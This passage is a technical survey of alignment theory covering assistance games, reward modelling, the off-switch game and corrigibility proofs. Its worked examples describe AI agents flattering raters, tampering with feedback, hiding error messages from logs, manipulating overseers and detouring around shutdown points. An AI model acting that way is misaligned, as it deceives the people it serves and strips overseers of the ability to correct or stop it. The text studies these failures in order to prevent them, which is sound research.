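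Hadfield-Menell has mostly defended the assistance game as a way to evaluate AI systems. In 2019, he called it a uniting framework that also fits debate, but said it did not quite subsume the other approaches. He described it as a formalization of the problem that let him compare them. He said it makes no sense to ask how well a system is doing without asking how someone instructed it, so the game measures how well the person and the machine do together. In 2021, he called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to such games would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because existing inference methods could not track the necessary uncertainty.

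The designs still differ in situations that the game leaves out. Suppose Anna always buys apples, and her imitator, her approval-directed agent and her assistance robot all buy them for her. A game about shopping gives all three the same score. Then each machine receives evidence that apples are making Anna ill, which she hasn't noticed. If the assistance robot's θ covers her health, it stops buying them or tells her. The imitator keeps buying them, because Anna would. The approval-directed agent stops if it predicts that she would rate stopping higher, which depends on whether it predicts the rating of an Anna who has seen the evidence.

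The assistance robot's advantage here depends on a correct model of how Anna's behaviour relates to her values. Carroll considers this the weak point of CIRL, because the assumed model of the person shapes her every interaction with the machine. Iterated amplification and debate also assume that people reason well, but only in settings chosen to let them deliberate carefully. He thinks this makes their assumptions less fundamental, although both methods need far better imitation learning than existed when he wrote.

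## Feedback as evidence or as the thing maximized

When Anna rates her robot's work, the robot can use the rating to learn what she wants, or it can make high ratings its goal. The diagrams that Everitt and colleagues drew in 2019 help separate these designs by tracing how a person's values reach an agent's reward.

### How values reach the reward

A causal influence diagram shows variables as nodes and influences as arrows. Chance nodes stand for things the agent doesn't choose, such as whether it rains. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, such as whether to hand Anna an umbrella. Diamond utility nodes stand for the quantities the agent tries to maximize, such as Anna's comfort.

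A solid arrow means one variable affects another, so rain and the umbrella each have an arrow to Anna's comfort. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Here it would run from the weather forecast to the umbrella decision. The agent has a reason to influence something only if solid arrows lead from its decision, through that thing, to its utility.

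In the diagram of CIRL, an arrow runs directly from the person's values, θ, to the reward at every step. Her actions also depend on θ, and they both change the world and, through information links, give the robot evidence about what she wants. The robot can influence her actions, but it gains nothing by getting her to act as though she were pleased, because her behaviour affects the reward only by changing the world. Everitt and colleagues add that the robot may still be unsure how much reward it has received when the game ends.

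Reward modelling is the approach behind RLHF. Designers train a model on a person's feedback, and the model's output becomes the agent's reward. In the diagram's notation, the feedback D and the reward R at step i are

Dᵢ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sᵢ, Aᵢ; θ)

Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

G is the process by which the person responds to the states S and actions A so far, and M is the reward model, which learns from all the earlier feedback. θ affects the reward only through the feedback D, which the agent's actions also affect. An action at step 3 can therefore change the feedback at step 3 and, through the model, the reward from step 4 onwards. The agent can get better feedback by doing good work or by misleading the person.

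One way to remove the incentive to mislead is to have the agent predict the results of each plan and score them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization. Changing the reward function to give higher rewards then doesn't raise a plan's score. But the agent still acts on any mistakes in the current function.

Act-based agents have the same causal diagram as supervised learning, in which the agent's answer can't affect the label used to score it. For an approval-directed agent, the label is the overseer's rating, so the diagram no longer fits if the agent's actions influence that rating, as when a robot refills Anna's wine glass three times before she rates dinner.

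These diagrams show what would benefit an agent that maximizes its utility node. Everitt and colleagues call that utility "a kind of fiction", because a system receives no reward after its training ends. They argue that the fiction still predicts behaviour, since the system keeps acting as if it were maximizing its training reward.

### Three uses of a rating

Suppose Anna's robot reports on the household accounts every month. An honest report shows where she has overspent. It is worth 5 to her, and she rates it 5. A flattering report understates the overspending. It is worth 3 to her, but she rates it 8. The robot could also alter the rating app so that it records 10 whatever she enters. Altering the app would be worth 0 to her, and she would rate it 0 if the robot asked her first.

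The robot might use her ratings as evidence of what each report is worth to her. It might instead predict how she would rate each action and take the one with the highest predicted rating, or it might try to raise the score it receives. The table shows the numbers the robot compares in each case.

| How the robot uses ratings | Honest report | Flattering report | Altered app | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
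| Evidence, knowing that flattery adds 5 points | 5 | 3 | 0 | Reports honestly |
| Evidence, taking her ratings at face value | 5 | 8 | 0 | Flatters her |
| A prediction that chooses the action | 5 | 8 | 0 | Flatters her |
| A received score to raise | 5 | 8 | 10 | Alters the app |

Using ratings as evidence is therefore not enough to make the robot honest. The robot that takes them at face value is trying to give Anna the most valuable report, but is wrong about which one that is. A robot that is unsure whether flattery inflates ratings can do better. If it assigns probability p to flattery adding 5 points, it expects the flattering report to be worth 8 − 5p, so it reports honestly whenever p is above 0.6.

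The robots also respond differently to bad news. Suppose a shop declines Anna's card two weeks after a flattering report. A robot that uses ratings as evidence can infer that the report misled her and raise p, unless it started out certain that flattery has no effect. The predicting robot changes its reports only if it now expects different ratings. The robot that maximizes its score has no reason to change its reports as long as the app still records 10.

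The predicting robot would do better if it predicted the rating Anna would give on careful reflection, as Christiano proposes. If she would rate the flattering report 3 after an hour with her bank statements, such a robot would report honestly.

### Learning first or learning while acting

An agent that uses feedback as evidence can finish learning before it acts or keep learning as it acts. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive alignment plan that researchers used to discuss. They would first apply IRL to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, and then train an AI to maximize it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed CIRL partly to address this plan's problems.

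*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares the two arrangements. In reward learning, one module infers what the person wants and another acts on the result. In assistance, a single policy does both while maximizing a reward that only the person knows.

On the podcast TalkRL, Shah illustrated the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three need the same crust. An assistance robot makes the crust, asks Alice which filling she wants when she gets home, and finishes the pie. A reward learner can't do this because it can't ask questions once it has started to act. If it starts before Alice gets home, it has to guess the filling, with a one in three chance of being right if she is equally likely to want each. If it waits to ask her, the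 crust won't be ready when she arrives.

Assistance also gives the robot a reason to ask only useful questions. A reward learner trying to learn all of θ might ask Alice what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if aliens landed. Her answers would be evidence about θ, but an assistance robot has no reason to ask about aliens unless it expects them to land. It can also learn by watching her while it helps. If it sees her collecting the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a reward learner would watch her make a whole pie before helping with the next one.

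The two arrangements are equivalent if the assistance robot first only communicates with the person and then only acts. The reward learner can still be unsure of θ when it starts to act, and it can maximize the average reward over the possibilities, but it can't plan for what it will learn later. Shah added that people can use the same human-feedback algorithms to train either kind of system, so the training method doesn't determine which kind they get. The comparison is between ideal agents and doesn't cover how to build them.

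Even an accurate inference about what people want can be a bad goal to maximize. In Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a robot infers what people want from the state of their surroundings when it arrives. If a vase stands unbroken on a table where anyone could knock it off, someone probably wants it intact. But a robot that maximized the inferred reward would strongly prefer to leave everything as it was, because the inference relies on the assumption that people have already arranged things to suit themselves. Shah calls this status quo bias. To avoid it, the robot uses the inference as a starting belief in an assistance problem and updates that belief as it interacts with people.

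An assistant can also leave the final decision to the person. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out that an assistant unsure of the person's reward has to be more cautious when acting for her than when advising her, because she can ignore bad advice.

### Rating one action and taking another

Altering the rating app is an example of tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. The assistant might learn to change her preferences so that she is easier to satisfy.

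The remedy combines approval with a change in which action the person rates. Like Christiano's Arthur, the agent doesn't plan to earn more approval later, but this isn't enough if an action can change its own rating. Suppose Anna's robot can tidy the kitchen, which she rates 1, or press a button that adds 10 to the next score, which she rates 0. If the robot receives a score for the action it just took, tidying earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so it learns to press the button.

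In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and training uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action. If pressing the button adds 10 to any rating and the robot presses it with probability p, the average rating is 1 + 10p when the robot asks about tidying and 10p when it asks about pressing. The button raises both averages equally, so training favours tidying for any p.

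In general, the method works if the feedback that the agent observes has the form

δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where δ(s, k) is the person's true approval of the action k that the agent asked about in situation s, and c(s′) is an error that depends only on the situation s′ that follows. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is then the same as it would be without any tampering.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by moving a block. The table shows how often the recorded feedback was wrong by more than 10 at some point in an episode, and the agent's average true reward.

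| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, with feedback it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6 per cent in the last row is probably accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. Agents trained on approval of the action taken didn't go looking for blocks, but they threw any they came across on the way to the apples and then continued. The agent that faced a penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

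These results come from two training runs per agent, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. Real people might find decoupled approval harder to give, because they would have to imagine the results of actions that the agent didn't take.

The proof also fails if an action can raise its own ratings without raising those of other actions. Uesato and colleagues call such an action self-aggrandizing. Suppose the robot gives Anna a talk on how useful its talks are, which adds 10 to her rating of talks but nothing to her rating of tidying. If the robot gives a talk with probability p, her ratings average 10p for talks and 1 for tidying, so training favours talks once the robot gives them more than one time in ten. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

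They note that an agent that is unsure of its designer's preferences, as in CIRL, also has a reason to keep its feedback reliable. But such an agent needs accurate estimates of its own uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks. Decoupled approval doesn't need these estimates, but it can't correct the person's judgement. Anna would rate the flattering report 8 even if the robot only asked about it and never sent it.

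### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed RLHF when the person giving feedback sees only part of the AI's work. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the person sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log is empty, she can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the program.

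Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −7 because nobody knows to fix it, and not trying is worth 0. Installing with errors visible is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth −0.5. But the person can judge only what she sees. If she thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability h, it looks worth −7h to her, and installing with errors hidden looks worth 3 − 3.5h. This is more than 0.5 whenever h is below about 0.71, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors unless she is very suspicious of empty logs.

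Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent makes a person overestimate its work more, and makes that work look better to her, than the best policy would. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive her.

The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to avoid being underestimated. A PhD student might spend a whole meeting showing his supervisor what he has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, an agent whose supervisor distrusts empty logs might fill them with details she doesn't want to read.

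Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where what happened completely determines what the person sees. If RLHF favors a policy that looks best to her but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. They assume that she usually prefers whatever she believes to be better, and they expect real people to cause problems at least as bad.

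Designers could instead treat a person's judgements as evidence and model what she saw and believed. In four tests with a simulated person, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for her limited view found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

Even a perfect model of the human's beliefs can leave the reward uncertain. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the agent can learn only the average value of the two cases from her judgements. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely and the average is 6. Her judgements fit a reward of 6 in both cases, but they would fit equally well if the reward were 106 with errors hidden and −94 with errors shown. If the agent adopted this second pair of rewards, it would hide its errors, and no amount of the same kind of feedback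 would correct it.

*AssistanceZero* lists RLHF's incentives for deception among the drawbacks that assistance games resolve. An assistance agent gains nothing just from making a good impression. But if its prior belief favours the wrong reward function and the person's judgements fit both that function and the right one, it may still hide its errors. Its advantage is that it can remain unsure and look for evidence that would settle the matter, for example by asking her whether she minds hidden errors. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people question the agent, and combining easy partial checks with a few laborious full ones.

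### Plans that fool the evaluator

A better-informed evaluator would prevent some of these failures. But Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that improving the evaluator would not solve the problem if the agent's goal is a high evaluation. He imagines an agent that proposes plans for making diamonds and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. The agent's goal is to find the plan with the highest grade. A plan that makes many diamonds gets a good grade, but a plan that confuses the grader might get a better grade, so the agent has a reason to search for confusing plans.

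If the grade were the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while, the agent would look for a plan that would fool him, without having to tamper with anything. Carey had argued that an agent searching widely would come across its predictor's mistakes. Turner adds that an agent motivated by evaluations would have no reason to avoid them.

Turner compares two children. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to learn what impresses her and how to fake it. Turner would give up approval-directed agents for the same reason, unless they chose from a small set of actions. He thinks an agent that could propose any three-paragraph plan would find some that seriously misled its overseer. He doesn't object to grading an agent's behaviour during training, since a reward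 can shape what a system comes to want without becoming the thing it wants.

Rohin Shah replied that giving an agent a direct goal runs a similar risk. The mother may try to raise a child who values hard work and instead get one who values difficulty, takes ever harder courses and gets worse grades. A trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds may produce a system that pursues pictures. Shah thought the size of the errors would determine which approach was worse, and that a grader might be good enough that the agent could not exploit its remaining flaws. He also saw no inherent safety in an agent that considers only two or three plans, because some process has to select those plans.

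Turner answered that a direct goal doesn't have to be perfect, because the agent isn't searching for plans that exploit its flaws. Shah doubted that the difference was so clear. He imagined an AI that wants diamonds and finds that it can save energy in its factories by allowing some impurities. To decide how many impurities are acceptable, it has to examine the limits of its own concept of a diamond, and its search for ways to save energy will keep finding cases near those limits. Another participant defended a narrower version of Turner's claim: training can instil the wrong aim in either kind of agent, but an agent that seeks high grades also works against its grader.

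Christiano's internal approval-direction is one way to keep an agent from searching for such plans. An assistance agent doesn't try to fool anyone, but if it searches widely, it may still choose a plan that scores far too high under its estimate of θ.

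## Theorems on when an agent defers

An agent that overrates a plan is most dangerous when nobody can stop it. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, and does not manipulate or deceive the people who might ask for them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot that shares a person's payoff would leave its off switch enabled.

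### Act, wait or switch off

The robot is considering a single action, worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act without consulting her, which is worth U.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. If she lets it go ahead, the result is worth U, and if she switches it off, the result is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

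The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's belief about U, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action if it is worth U. The robot waits if Δ is above zero.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

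Suppose Anna's robot is about to clear out the fridge. With probability 0.6 the food is old and clearing it is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.4 the food is for tonight's party and clearing it is worth −10. The expected value of acting immediately is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for Anna's decision and she judges perfectly, it clears the fridge only when she wants it to, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The incentive to wait is 6 − 2 = 4.

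The robot gains by waiting because Anna's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of what was in the fridge, waiting would be worth only 1. The incentive to wait also shrinks as the robot grows more confident. If it were 99 per cent sure that the food was old, Anna's perfect judgement would add only 0.1, so it would not wait if asking her reduced the payoff by more than that. The game assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff.

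### A fallible person and an overconfident robot

Now suppose Anna judges rightly with probability p, whatever is in the fridge. Waiting is worth

6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

This is more than 2 only if p is above 0.6. The threshold equals the robot's own chance of being right if it acts, so the robot waits only if Anna is the more reliable judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

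They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. The second is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

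If the robot is wrongly certain that clearing the fridge is worth +10, it values acting at 10 and waiting at 10p. When p is 1, it is indifferent between the two. When p is 0.99, it values waiting at 9.9, so it acts and throws away the party food. Anna would almost certainly have stopped it, but the robot regards any objection from her as a mistake.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Suppose Anna is right 55 per cent of the time and the designers make the robot treat the two kinds of food as equally likely, though the true odds are still 0.6 to 0.4. The robot values acting at 0 and waiting at 0.5, so it waits. At the true odds, however, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1.5. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and inflating the uncertainty reduced that value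 more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Certainty might be a problem even if the robot is right about what is good for people. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that pursues everyone's welfare and treats that objective as settled. Killing people would defeat the objective, but the agent might still gain by manipulating the few people who can override it into never doing so. Their welfare is a small part of the total, so harming them reduces it only slightly. Clark estimates that this loss deters the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that the agent would secure by controlling them. If controlling them secured 1 per cent of the goal, at least 80 million of 8 billion people would have to hold the veto.

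The estimate depends on a ratio that Clark sets to one without evidence. It also assumes that total welfare is the sum of each person's welfare, that only the captured overseers suffer, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a further reason to leave them free. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain of its objective would defer under the conditions of the off-switch game.

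### An error that advice can't correct

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot has reasonable beliefs and knows how θ determines the person's reward. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied what happens when programmers get the reward function wrong. He used a supervision POMDP, a game in which the person recommends an action at each step and the AI decides whether to take it.

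In his basic game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe route earns the person 1. A risky route earns her 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the AI believe that the risky route earns 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The faulty AI therefore prefers the risky route whatever θ is, and the person's advice can't change this preference. The AI assumes that she recommends the best action at least 99 per cent of the time, so when she recommends the safe route, it treats this as a rare mistake.

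The person loses 50 when the AI is faulty and θ is 1. This happens in 5 per cent of cases, so it lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in each of the other 95 per cent, which adds at most 1.9, so her expected payoff is negative however well she advises.

Carey then added a step to the risky route at which the human can tell the AI to shut down. The faulty AI treats this instruction as more advice and ignores it. The table shows what happens when programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey the instruction, and when they try to fix the weaknesses of that solution.

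| Design | What the faulty AI does when θ is 1 | Can the person expect to gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey | Continues | No |
| Hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but a detour avoids the point where she can stop it | Takes the detour | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a correct AI also does | No, 0 |
| Shutting down earns as much as continuing, and the detour costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
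| Shutting down earns as much as continuing, and the detour earns a little | Takes the detour | No |

The last two rows use a version of utility indifference, which compensates an agent for shutting down so that it has no reason to resist. Whether this method works depends on a tiny change in the value of the detour. Carey points out that the detour could easily be worth something, for example if the AI could use the parts of the shutdown mechanism for another purpose.

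An AI could also check its model of the person before trusting it. Smitha Milli and colleagues propose a method in which the AI follows the person's recommendations for a fixed period, then acts on its own model only if that model would have predicted them accurately. Carey describes an AI whose world model treats two actions as one, so that whenever it tries to take the good action it takes the bad one. This AI predicts the recommendations perfectly, so it passes the test and then takes the bad action indefinitely, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

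These examples break the off-switch theorem's assumptions, so they do not contradict it. Carey objects that people need a shutdown button most when the designers' other assumptions have failed. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if its reward function is wrong. He thinks such a system could be described within the CIRL framework, but does not construct one.

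### Four conditions for shutdown alignment

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a more general shutdown problem. An AI first does something that may influence a person, the person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI then decides what to do. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could manipulate a user into staying or open a new window after she asks it to stop.

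They distinguish between following a person's instructions and doing what she needs without them. An AI is shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever she asks.
- **Vigilance:** it makes sure that she asks whenever, given what she can see, shutting down would be better for her than continuing.
- **Caution:** shutting it down would not, on average, leave her worse off than a neutral level of 0. This stops the AI from making itself indispensable.

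An AI is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever that would be better for her given what she can see, whether or not she asks. Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

1. By the time it decides whether to shut down, it knows her values with certainty.
2. Its decision determines whether it actually shuts down.
3. She never asks it to shut down when continuing would be better.
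4. Apart from her values, it knows everything that she could see when she decided whether to ask.

In the proof, the agent knows the person's values and what she saw, so it can work out when she would certainly ask it to stop. By the third condition, she asks only when stopping is better, so an agent that maximizes her reward stops. The second condition ensures that its decision to stop takes effect. If the agent had already handed its work to a copy of itself, for example, switching off the original would not end the work.

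Shutdown alignment is weaker than shutdown instructability because it doesn't require obedience. A chatbot could manipulate a user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then correct for this by doing the opposite of what she asks. It would shut down whenever she needed it to, so it would be shutdown aligned. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, its disobedience would leave her worse off than if it had shut down.

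The first condition is also very demanding, because it removes the uncertainty that gave the robot a reason to wait in the off-switch game. Carey and Everitt reconnect uncertainty and deference in another theorem. Suppose a shutdown-aligned agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down indiscriminately, and can never rule out that stopping is better when the person asks it to stop or wrongly fails to ask. Then it must let her give an informed instruction and obey it.

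Their counterexample shows how a wrong prior can spoil this. A person wants one of three options, and the AI can manipulate her before she says which. The AI gains a little by manipulating her and believes that this shifts her answer by one place, so it manipulates her and corrects for the shift. If its belief is right, she gets slightly more than the 2/3 she could expect from an AI that left her alone and did as she said. If the manipulation has no effect on her answer, the AI gives her the wrong option and she gets −2/3.

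Carey and Everitt propose maximizing a reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as strict constraints. An agent that does this is shutdown instructable by definition, but vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility. Designers don't have that utility, and if they did, they could tell the AI to maximize it.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

A person may also judge badly because she lacks information that the AI has. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation, though both still want the same outcome and the human is rational.

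In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

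If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code. She allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and stops it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. The players' average payoff over the four combinations is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then gives +3 or −1. When the assistant waits, she can infer that the code is modern, so she allows it only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. Under the best policies, then, the assistant sometimes bypasses her even though she is rational and it aims to serve her interests.

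Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the person without loss if she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. In between, giving her more information doesn't always lead the assistant to defer more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the optimal assistant always defers if she can see only the first digit. If she sees the whole number, it runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

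Letting the assistant send messages also has a mixed effect. If it can tell her everything it has seen, it can always defer. If it can send only a limited number of different messages, adding one more can change its best policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. The payoff never falls when the players get more information or more messages, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, such as keeping control.

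An assistant can also influence a person's decision by limiting what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found three reasons why an assistant with exactly her goals might do this:

- **To tell her something.** She asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions from the list.
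- **To find out what she wants.** She has to choose between two computers that both suit ordinary processing. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, and her choice tells it which type to book for her in future.
- **To prevent mistakes.** One of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better. In the researchers' model, a person makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. With their parameter for her rationality set to 1, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

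The first reason disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it knows without any time or effort. If she is rational and can also tell it everything, the second disappears too. Emmons and colleagues still expect these problems to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

Sharing a goal removes some reasons for hiding information. When RLHF trains an agent to please a person who sees only a log, the agent can learn to hide error messages. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software with logging turned off and succeeds half the time. The person can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which gives her 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5, so an assistant that maximizes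 her payoff shows her its errors.

### Giving deference its own term

In all these games, an assistant defers only when it expects deferring to improve the person's payoff. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference part of the objective instead. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms:

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

U₁ is +1 if the agent waits for the person and −1 if it acts or switches itself off. U₂ penalizes it for changing the chance that the off switch works, U₃ rewards true statements, and U₄ penalizes side effects that remove future options. U₅ is the ordinary value of the task, which lies between −B and B. Among other conditions, the weights must satisfy

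α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The condition holds because 22 + 10.5 + 10 = 42.5, which is less than 43. Waiting scores 43 on the deference term and acting scores −43, so this term favours waiting by 86. The truthfulness, side-effect and task terms together can favour acting by at most 85. Anna's robot would therefore wait even if it were certain that clearing the fridge was worth +10 and that she usually judged badly.

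Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, every optimal policy waits whenever it can, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. The proof covers one round of the off-switch game with private information and doesn't assume that the person is rational. Nayebi contrasts the design with methods such as RLHF, which merge all norms into one learned score, but the design also adds its terms into one number. The guarantee comes from the sizes of the weights.

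Deferring doesn't guarantee a good result. If Anna is right only 30 per cent of the time, the robot still waits, even though waiting is worth −1 and acting is worth 2. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, and guarantees both by adding two assumptions. The person must stop the agent whenever her information suggests that acting would be worse than stopping, and stopping must be worth at least 0 on average.

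Nayebi also proves that when a network learns these terms imperfectly, the chance that the agent fails to wait, lies or causes avoidable side effects is at most a constant multiple of the errors in its learned objective and its planning. Nayebi extends the result to tasks with many steps and to agents that create other agents. The result doesn't cover an agent that an attacker has modified, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether such an agent will ever violate corrigibility.

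Nayebi concludes that the remaining work is the ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering good data and generalizing from it. That is still a lot of work, because the bound assumes that the learned objective is close to the intended one in every situation, including those missing from the training data. The theorem's guarantee covers the robot's mistakes about the fridge, but not its mistakes about what counts as waiting for Anna.

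### Deferring because the overseer would approve

An approval-directed agent can defer without being uncertain about what the person wants. Suppose Anna would rate "ask first" 0.9 and "clear the fridge without asking" 0.3. An agent that predicts these ratings asks first, even if it is certain that the food is old. It doesn't compare her reliability with its own, because her reliability affects its choice only through her ratings.

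This works only if Anna rates asking highest. If she is in meetings all day and hates interruptions, she might rate asking 0.4 and clearing the fridge 0.8, and the agent would clear it. She might also rate clearing it higher because she shares the agent's mistake about the food. In the off-switch game, the person's judgement matters when she answers the robot, but here it also matters earlier, when the agent predicts whether she would want it to ask.

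The table shows what Anna can expect to get from each of the three designs in the fridge example. In the first two cases, she would rate asking highest, and the approval-directed agent predicts this correctly. In the third, she hates interruptions.

| Agent | It is certain the food is old, but the food is for the party; Anna is right 95% of the time | Its odds are correct; Anna is right 30% of the time | As in the first case, but she hates interruptions |
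|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance robot | Acts: −10 | Acts: 2 | Acts: −10 |
| Approval-directed agent | Asks: −0.5 | Asks: −1 | Acts: −10 |
| Agent with a deference term | Asks: −0.5 | Asks: −1 | Asks: −0.5 |

The approval-directed agent also needs accurate predictions in the situations where deferring matters most. If its predictor learned from ordinary Fridays that Anna likes an empty fridge, the agent might clear the fridge on the day of the party too, and she could rate the action 0 only after the food was gone.

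An error about shutdown would be harder to correct, since an agent that wrongly predicted its overseer would approve of its staying on might not give her another chance to rate it. If Christiano is right that a crude predictor can foresee people's objections to losing control, the agent would still defer in the cases that matter most, unless a wide search found a way of staying on that the predictor badly overrated.

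## Inferring values through a model of human rationality

A robot that infers a person's values from her actions has to assume something about how her values produce them. In the office-supplies game, two reasonable assumptions gave different estimates of θ, but both led the robot to make staples. Other assumptions would fit the person's behaviour equally well and lead it to make paperclips.

### One behaviour, three explanations

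Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy π is what the planner produces from her reward:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Suppose Anna makes staples whenever she can choose between staples and paperclips. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this:

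| Planner | Reward | Why she makes staples | What a robot maximizing that reward would make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for staples, 0 for paperclips | They are the best option | Staples |
| Anti-rational | −1 for staples, 0 for paperclips | They are the worst option | Paperclips |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | She would make them whatever the reward was | Either |

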